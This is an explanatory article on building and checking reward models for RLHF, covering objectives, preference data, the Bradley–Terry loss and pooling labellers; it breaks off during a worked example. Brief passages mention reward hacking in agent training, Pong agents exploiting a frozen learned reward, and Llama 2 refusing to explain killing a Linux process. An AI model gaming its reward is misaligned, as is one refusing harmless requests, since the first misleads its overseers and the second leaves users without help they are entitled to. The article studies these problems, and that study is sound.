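# Building and Checking Reward Models in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

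## How RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to write text that people prefer. Developers first train a language model on example answers so that it can follow requests. They then collect human comparisons between answers to the same request, and train a second language model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used this procedure to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method with ChatGPT's success.

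A prompt is the text of a request, and a completion is the whole text a model writes in response. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over completions for each prompt. The reward model's score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the quality the developers want but nobody can compute directly. Training pushes the policy towards completions that earn a high proxy reward, including those the reward model overrates. Textbook reinforcement learning needs no such estimate because the environment supplies the reward.

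### The ordinary loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, one step at a time. At step t the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a with probability π(a | s), where π is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), known as the transition or the dynamics, and returns a reward r(s, a). The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

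maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The room's physics determines the transition from one state to the next. The reward could be one point for every minute the room stays within a degree of the target. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings. Switching the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm earns more points, so over many episodes the policy settles on that behavior.

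The heater's output in one minute affects the temperature in the next, so the agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. The scoring rule never changes. A minute at 70°F earns a point and a minute at 90°F does not, however strange the policy becomes.

### The RLHF loop

In the standard form of RLHF for language models, the training program draws a prompt x from a dataset and the policy generates a completion y. The reward model takes both and returns one number, r(x, y). The program uses that number to update the policy, then draws another prompt, which does not depend on the previous completion. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, because each episode ends after one completion and one reward. There are no later rewards to discount, so implementations set the discount factor γ to 1.

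One can also describe the process one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) does. The policy observes the text so far, and its action is the next token. The transition only appends that token to the text, so the policy has no unknown dynamics to learn. It still receives a single score, at the end.

RLHF keeps the policy and the reinforcement learning algorithm but changes almost everything around them. A list of prompts replaces the environment's starting states, a trained model replaces the reward function, and there is no transition function. The policy also starts as a pretrained language model with many abilities, rather than from random behaviour. The prompts and the reward model make up nearly all of its environment, and during this stage it learns about good and bad answers only through one number per completion.

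An agent can train on a learned reward and still act in an ordinary environment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) kept the simulators for Atari games and robot tasks and hid only the score. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward that predicted those choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on that reward. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward across eight robot tasks. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from about 900 comparisons.

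The games and robot tasks in these experiments came with a true reward, which the researchers withheld from the agent and used afterwards to grade it. This let them see when the learned reward had gone wrong and when it had done well. With 1,400 simulated comparisons on the robot tasks, for example, the learned reward trained slightly better agents than the true one, perhaps because it gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually led to success. Language training lacks this check because an essay or a piece of advice has no true reward to measure against.

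Training language models as agents has since brought back the environment. A coding agent runs a command, reads the output and edits a file, and each action affects what it sees next. The reward may come from a program, such as a test suite, but often a person or another model has to judge how good the result was. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using one language model to grade search tasks and another to mark research reports as satisfying, partly satisfying or failing each criterion on a list. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, names reward hacking (behaviour that earns a high reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure) as the common failure in this kind of training.

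| | Thermostat | Christiano and colleagues | Single-turn RLHF | Agents with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode starts from | room temperature | state of a game or simulated robot | prompt from a dataset | a task and a working environment |
| One action | heater on or off | game move or robot movement | a whole completion | a message or tool call |
| What follows | the temperature changes | the simulator computes the next state | nothing | the tool returns its output |
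| Source of the reward | fixed rule | model trained on comparisons | model trained on comparisons | tests, answer checks or a learned judge |

### In what sense a reward is static

Both kinds of reward can be called static, in different senses. The thermostat's rule is fixed and, within the problem as posed, correct by definition, because the task is to collect the points it awards. The designer may still have written a bad rule. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that must clean a table, for which any simple formula is likely to reward something other than a clean table. In such cases the formula doesn't match what the designer wants, but anyone can read the formula.

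A reward model also adds estimation error. Developers usually freeze it while they train the policy, so it behaves like a fixed rule during a run, but they can retrain it between runs. Ouyang and colleagues note that this cycle can be repeated indefinitely by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. Most of their comparisons, though, came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons were not used in training about 70% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so disagreement among people accounts for much of the error.

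Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the reward model. In their main method, people labelled new clips throughout the run, and the reward model kept learning from them. When it learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training, the results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. These agents were maximising a learned reward that captured only part of the game.

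Human preferences also drift over time, and may shift even within a session as a labeller works through many examples. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the mathematics of reinforcement learning instead assumes a reward that returns a definite value for a given state and action. On this view, even a perfectly accurate reward model would capture preferences only at one point in time.

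### The objective and its solution

If the score can be wrong, maximising it without limit is unwise. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which RLHF starts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over completions drawn from the policy, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets how much each nat subtracts from the reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

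This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible completions, and define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches only when π = π_opt. So the best policy is π_opt, the reference policy with every completion reweighted by the exponential of its score.

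Suppose the reference policy produces answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of B relative to A rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the optimal policy produces B 45% of the time, at a divergence of 0.4 nats from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the optimal policy produces B almost always, at a divergence of 2.3 nats. The results are the same if the extra point is a mistake and the two answers are equally good. An error of e points multiplies the relative odds of a completion by exp(e/β), so with a small β, a modest scoring error can make the policy produce the overscored answer almost every time. A larger β limits this effect, but it limits real improvements in the same proportion.

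Solving the formula for r also gives the reward in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a policy directly on comparisons with no separate reward model, a method they call direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Computing Z requires a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible, so RLHF approaches the solution by sampling. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, makes completions more likely when they score higher than a second network predicted, and limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each completion's score with the average score of a group of completions for the same prompt.

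### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training. It draws n completions from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing n selects more strongly for a high score, so varying n is a convenient way to study what happens when the score is wrong.

To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers need to know how far it moves from the reference policy. The usual formula for its KL divergence from that policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. By this measure, the divergence grows slowly, since taking about sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is not exact in general, and that its gap from the true divergence can grow without bound. For example,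 if the reference policy always writes the same completion, the true divergence is zero for every n, while the formula's value keeps rising with n.

Best-of-n is also closely related to the exponential solution above. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant that picks among the n draws at random, with weights proportional to the exponential of the score divided by a temperature λ. As n grows, the variant's output distribution approaches the reweighted policy, and the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As λ approaches zero, the variant becomes ordinary best-of-n. Sampling and reinforcement learning can therefore produce similar policies, and the reward model's errors affect both.

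### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra argue that RLHF has a structural weakness beyond the errors of any one reward model, which they call objective mismatch. Three parts of the process are, in their words, "numerically decoupled". Reward model training minimises mistakes on a fixed set of comparisons, policy training maximises the reward model's score, and evaluation measures something else, such as users' preferences or marks on a mathematics test. No part optimises the quantity that the next one measures, yet developers tend to assume that success in one carries over to the next.

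The term "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and plans with those predictions. The rewards in that setting are real, and the agent learns a model of the dynamics. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 such models for cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. When they tested the models on data from across the range of states, they found no clear relation between a model's accuracy and the reward its controller earned.

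They then deliberately tried to make a controller fail without making its model's predictions worse. They started with a cartpole model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, but the model's fit to its validation data improved slightly, so anyone choosing between the two models by a standard accuracy check would have picked the altered one.

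That example proves only that such failures can exist, and ordinary training is not designed to find them. The problem is also less severe in general than the example suggests. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relation between model learning and policy performance highly nuanced, and cites a Bayesian argument that learning from one-step predictions is optimal in theory.

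In both cartpole and RLHF, developers fit a model to one objective and then optimise against it for a different one. The fall from 176 to 98 in cartpole was visible because the environment supplied the reward, but in RLHF the reward itself is learned, so a policy that exploits it will show a rising score. Lambert and Calandra likewise warn that many remedies from model-based reinforcement learning will not transfer to RLHF, because they rely on a true reward.

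Lambert and Calandra wrote a position paper, and its evidence is known faults in deployed models. Llama 2, Meta's chat model, refused to explain how to kill (stop) a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". Such cases show that the result differed from the intention, but not where the fault arose. The reward model may have overvalued refusals, or the labellers may have preferred them. Lambert and Calandra grant that DPO tightens one of the three links by tying the reward and the policy together, but the choice of preference data and the evaluation remain as loosely connected as before. How strongly a reward model's measured accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it is an empirical question that the decoupling argument alone cannot settle.

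### The place of RLHF in the recipes of 2026

In 2022, RLHF was central to turning a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert now lists three methods for doing this. Instruction tuning teaches the format of an answer and basic skills. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to compute the reward, for instance by running tests or checking a final answer.

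Developers have good reason to use a program instead of a reward model when a program can check the output. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its reinforcement learning data could be checked unambiguously, so the team never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes using verifiable rewards across a wider range of tasks. A single training stage, which used a form of GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt, covered mathematics, code, search and office work, as well as chat and safety, where it is less obvious what a program could check.

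The two kinds of reward overlap in practice. StepFun's developers split their training into verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, and for the non-verifiable tasks they used a reward model that compares each completion with a fixed reference answer. Yet even on science and mathematics questions, which are supposedly verifiable, their results were 2% better on average when a language model, rather than a standard answer-matching program, checked the answers. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes combining fixed rules with two kinds of learned reward model. The model's developers also added answers written by people, because they had noticed that models trained only on model-generated text drift towards verbose and formulaic prose.

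In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained an open base model in eight stages, ordered by how reliable the reward is. They began with supervised training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of agent training, and finally RLHF. Putting rewards that are hard to cheat first shortens the time the policy spends optimising rewards that are easy to cheat. The exception is instruction following, which runs early even though a language model does the judging. The researchers reasoned that the policy was already close to the desired behaviour, which left little room to game the judge, and they saw no serious hacking at that stage. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on training experience rather than full controlled comparisons.

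The final stage improved the model's performance on open-ended requests, as RLHF is meant to. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of such requests, its win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The creative writing score was still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the assistant that the base model's developers built from it, and the score on one search benchmark fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Arena-Hard's judge is itself a language model, so the win rates are also learned estimates of what people would prefer.

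## Turning human comparisons into a scalar reward

Each comparison used to train a reward model records only a prompt, the completions a labeller saw and the one the labeller chose. But the trained model can score any completion, including kinds of text that no labeller compared. The score depends on the labels, the formula that converts them into scores and the language model the developer started from.

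### Collecting the comparisons

Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert points out, it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Some qualities, such as tone, politeness and creativity, also have no single correct answer that a labeller could write down (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*).

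The completions usually come from the model the developer is about to train, or a closely related one, because models write differently. Labellers follow written instructions that set out priorities and difficult cases, such as those OpenAI published for InstructGPT. In an early Anthropic interface, labellers talked with a model and chose between two possible replies. The same person therefore wrote the prompt and judged the answer, and researchers have asked whether this favours replies that flatter the writer.

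A labeller can rate each completion separately, say from 1 to 5, or compare completions directly. Most developers train on comparisons, and those who collect ratings often convert them into pairs. In UltraFeedback, for example, the highest-rated completion for each prompt was paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Direct comparisons often use a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An even number of steps, such as Anthropic's eight, rules out ties. Before training, developers usually reduce the answer to a binary label, so "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" both become "A chosen, B rejected".

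The chosen completion may not be good. Lambert notes that every completion in a comparison may be wrong, in which case the label marks the least bad one.

Human preference data is slow and expensive to buy. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and says the buyer should expect to discard much of the early data. As of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many teams therefore avoid human labels. Some build pairs automatically, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one. Others give a language model the instructions and have it choose the better response.

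Human labels are also biased. Labellers tend to favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them, and they can give too much weight to the opening words of a completion. Instructions rarely mention these biases, so the reward model learns them from the labels.

### A current example

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they built a leading open reward model. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that passed their checks. Over 99% of the original pairs contain prompts or completions written by language models. Requests for information and coding questions make up more than 70% of the data, and over 95% of it is in English.

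In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, language models annotated each pair with a task category, ratings of how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Labellers then judged some of the pairs using these notes. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could also consult other AI models, but the protocol required them to make the decision themselves.

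The team used these human labels to steer a much larger number of machine labels, in a loop that ran eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair, fetch similar unlabelled pairs. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, fetch eight. Otherwise fetch 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives three pairs at p = 0.73 and one at p = 0.95.
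3. Have a group of language models label the fetched pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. If the best reward model from the first stage already scored the chosen completion above the rejected one, the team kept the pair unchanged. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-verified labels alone and used it to catch labels that contradicted them. A reward model that filters training data can pass on its own mistakes, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of this bias is unavoidable.

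Fewer than 20 people labelled pairs over about nine months. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in all, which is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs. Most of the "human feedback" was therefore labels that machines assigned by following human examples.

That small share had a large effect. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely raised the reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks, but about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. In a test of the first round alone, filtering with human labellers raised the average by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering with language models.

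A further test separated the effect of people's unaided preferences from the effect of the help they received. The initial reward model averaged 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the average to 71.4. The average reached 72.1 when people also had the notes on each pair, and 74.2 when they used the full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants. Most of the gain therefore came from checking, which makes sense because about three quarters of the pairs concern questions with a fairly objective answer.

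Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and measured how often each method reproduced the original label.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because people using AI tools made the original labels. Language models may also have scored low because of the judges available at the time, since the team could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. For mathematics and code, the team already found AI models more reliable than its labellers.

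Most surprisingly, the team improved their best model by taking some of the 14 million pairs that had failed the checks, swapping the chosen and rejected completions, and adding them to the training data. The model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many public preference labels are reversed. But the team did not examine the swapped pairs closely, so some of the gain may come from matching the preferences built into the benchmarks.

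### From choices to a loss

To train on these labels, developers need a formula that links scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so developers write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_chosen) gives

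P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average of the negative logarithm of their probabilities, so the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

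Suppose the reward model scores the chosen completion 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other completion, the same scores would have given the recorded choice a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Some papers print the two scores in the wrong order in the formula, and minimising that version would train the model to score rejected completions higher than chosen ones.

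| Score gap | Predicted probability that the higher-scored completion wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each training step raises the score of the response labeled better relative to the other's. The gradient on the score difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. In the example, this is 0.27 if the label agrees with the scores and 0.73 if it does not. A surprising label therefore moves the scores more than an expected one, and a wrong label on an easy pair does the most damage. This may be one reason checking the labels helped Skywork's models so much.

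If many labellers judge the same pair and 73% of them choose A, the average loss is lowest when A scores one point above B. If all of them choose A, a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further, so no finite gap is best.

### The network and its training

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token. Developers replace it with a linear head, a set of weights that turns a list of numbers into one number. The list is the network's internal representation of the last token, which can draw on the whole prompt and completion before it. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters it has 4,096 entries. The score is their weighted sum:

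r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the representation and w the weights. If the rest of the network stayed fixed, training would be logistic regression on the difference between the two completions' representations. In practice developers train the whole network, so the representation changes too.

Developers usually train a reward model for one epoch, or one pass through the data, because further passes lead it to memorise particular pairs. Liu and colleagues used one epoch in their development runs, with texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. For the final runs, they updated the network after every 10,240 pairs instead of every 256. Final performance stayed the same, and training used about 35% less computation.

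Prompts with several completions need more care because their comparisons overlap. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine completions per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and each completion appears in eight of them. If those pairs are scattered through the dataset, the network trains on the same text eight times in one epoch and overfits. The InstructGPT team instead put all the pairs for a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, which also stops prompts with many completions from dominating. Another option is to fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best completion from the full set, then of the best from those that remain. With two completions, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

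Some developers have tried to recover the strength of preference that binary labels discard. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

A pair rated 5 and 2 might get a margin of 3. A score gap of 1 would then give a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.31, and training would push the scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank with scale. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and every version with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original, which used the plain loss. They caution that the comparison covers only one family of models. *Open Rubric System* (2026) still describes single-score models fitted to Bradley–Terry as the standard form of reward in RLHF.

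### What comparisons cannot determine

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.2, and the loss is still 0.31. Adding any constant to every score for a prompt leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot determine these constants, however many are collected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

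A completion that scores 5 on a request for a poem is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a tax question. The network's scores include some offset for each prompt, and similar prompts may well get similar offsets, but the loss does not train these offsets to be correct. A rule like "keep every completion that scores above 3" may therefore select easy or unusual prompts rather than good answers. Comparing two policies by average score is safe when the prompts are the same, but can mislead when they differ.

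The standard uses of a reward model still work when a constant is added to every score for a prompt. Best-of-n sampling compares completions for one prompt, so their ranking stays the same. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the constant multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the normalising term Z cancels. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant. PPO relies on its second network to learn the constant for each prompt, so constants that are large or vary erratically between prompts make its updates noisier without changing the best policy.

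If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, comparisons determine the size of the gap between two completions' rewards, but that gap measures how consistently people choose one completion over the other, not how much better it is. The gap is 2.9 if 95% of labellers prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 1 if 73% prefer the version with sounder medical advice. Careless labelling also shrinks gaps. Because the optimal policy depends on the gap divided by β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, reinforcement learning will favour the preferred completion most strongly where labellers agreed most, whether or not the difference matters much.

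### Putting preferences on one scale

Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of a single scale for preferences back several centuries. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised weighing the goodness of an outcome against its probability. Bentham held that everything in life could be weighed, and Ramsey quantified the idea in 1931. Some economists doubted it. One objection is that people have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's, so any measurement depends on the social setting. Researchers who build reward models use the scale because it is useful, without settling this dispute.

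The scale implies preference rates that data can contradict. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the scores are one point apart at each step, so A must beat C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues report that cycles do occur, mostly among near ties and on subjective questions, and treat Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to data that sometimes doesn't fit it. They removed much of the conflict by having labellers prioritise objective and uncontroversial pairs, and by discarding pairs that a labeller could not decide.

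A single score also doesn't show the reasons for a judgement. A low score may reflect a factual error or an unfriendly tone, and *Open Rubric System* notes that this makes faults hard to trace. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences and found that their reward models tended to rely on superficial features such as text formatting. They say this observation needs more study.

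### Pooling different people

The standard loss treats all labels as if they came from one person with some random noise. But labellers differ in their values and circumstances, and the reward model usually gets no information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the labeller's identity and, if a dataset combines labels made for different purposes, the instructions the labeller followed.

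Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of completions, and a model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, standard training provably produces scores that rank completions by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A completion's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ both from what the majority prefers and from what would do the most good on average.

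Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. The developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, losing 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Including the information would benefit customers by 1.2 units on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer without it 1.4 points higher. The labels record that a minority preferred to include the information, but not how much those customers stood to gain from it.

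Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three completions A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, but B has the higher Borda count because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three pairs gives scores of about 1.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A. Without C in the dataset, the same people's labels would put A first. The ranking of two completions can thus depend on which other completions the developer sampled.

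These problems come from systematic disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise that is equally large for every completion. Ordinary lapses of attention may therefore do little harm to the ranking. In general, though, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings could recover it, but only if everyone used the numbers in the same way. The average is also not always the better target, since it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

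Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. A person who slightly prefers A to B can lower B's score by rating it below every other completion. Paid labellers have little to gain from this, but users who rate a product's answers might benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half the pairs, labellers had chosen the more helpful reply, and for the other half the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52% of the time, the model trained on harmlessness 4% and the combined model 25%. But the harmlessness model was no better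 than chance at judging helpfulness. Its accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 68.2% for the combined model.

They propose having the reward model output a range of scores for each completion instead of one. The range widens if labellers judged similar completions by conflicting standards. Models trained this way on the combined data attributed a larger share of the variation in scores to hidden context than models trained on either half, although they were given no information about the two sets of instructions. Ranking completions by the low end of the range cut the rate of preferring harmful replies to 13% in the best version, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The experiment measured only how the reward models ranked replies, not whether a policy trained on the low-end scores would resist jailbreaks.

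Other methods add information about the labeller. Liu, Shi and Sun review some that estimate how reliable each labeller is, and others that give different people or groups their own scoring functions. A developer who uses separate scoring functions still has to decide whose scores the policy should maximise, and collecting more data does not settle that choice. A developer who pools the labels instead combines people's preferences by Borda count by default.

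### What the base model contributes

A reward model is shaped by the language model it started from as well as by its labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models trained on the same pairs in the same way differ systematically depending on their starting model.

In their method, a reward model scores every token in the vocabulary as a reply to a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest to variants of "Freedom".

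The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. It used a list of words that psychologists sort into agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships ("friends", "love"). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were not just scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. The underlying language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before instruction tuning.

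Those ten models also differed in their training data. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. Across runs of different sizes, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

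More data does not always solve the problem. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the others. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may have preserved its leanings too.

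Gaps in the comparison data may explain this. Few preference pairs concern the greatest thing in the world, so the loss does little to constrain those scores, and they depend largely on the starting network. The same could happen on any subject the labels barely cover. The evidence so far comes mostly from one-word answers, although the earlier work found a similar pattern in near-optimal answers of up to nine tokens. No one has yet measured how strongly these leanings affect a policy that writes whole paragraphs.

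The Skywork results also show that the base model can still matter after training on 26 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen on the same data. Across seven benchmarks, the Llama version averaged 85.8 and the Qwen version 79.3. Those benchmarks test accuracy, so the difference may come more from the models' abilities than from their values.

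## Reward models that score steps, write critiques or apply rubrics

Four alternatives to the single score give more detail about a completion. Outcome reward models estimate at every token whether the answer will be correct, and process reward models score each reasoning step. Generative reward models write a judgement before giving a score. With rubrics, a language model checks the completion against a list of criteria written for the prompt.

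| Design | Input | Training target | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | prompt and completion | whether the final answer is correct | a probability at each token | mean, minimum or product of the probabilities |
| Process reward model | prompt and completion, split into steps | whether each step is correct | a score for each step | mean or minimum over the steps |
| Generative reward model | prompt, one or more completions, judging instructions | the preferred completion or a known score | a written judgement ending in a verdict or score | the score, the verdict's probability or a count of wins |
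| Rubric | prompt, completion, list of criteria | usually none, since an existing model acts as judge | yes or no for each criterion | weighted share of criteria met |

The designs differ most on a solution that contains a mistake but reaches the right answer. Suppose a school is taking seven groups of eight pupils, plus three teachers in all, on a trip in minibuses that seat ten passengers. How many minibuses does it need? A model writes:

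1. 7 × 8 = 56 pupils.
2. 56 + 3 = 58 people.
3. 58 ÷ 10 = 5.8, so the school needs 6 minibuses.

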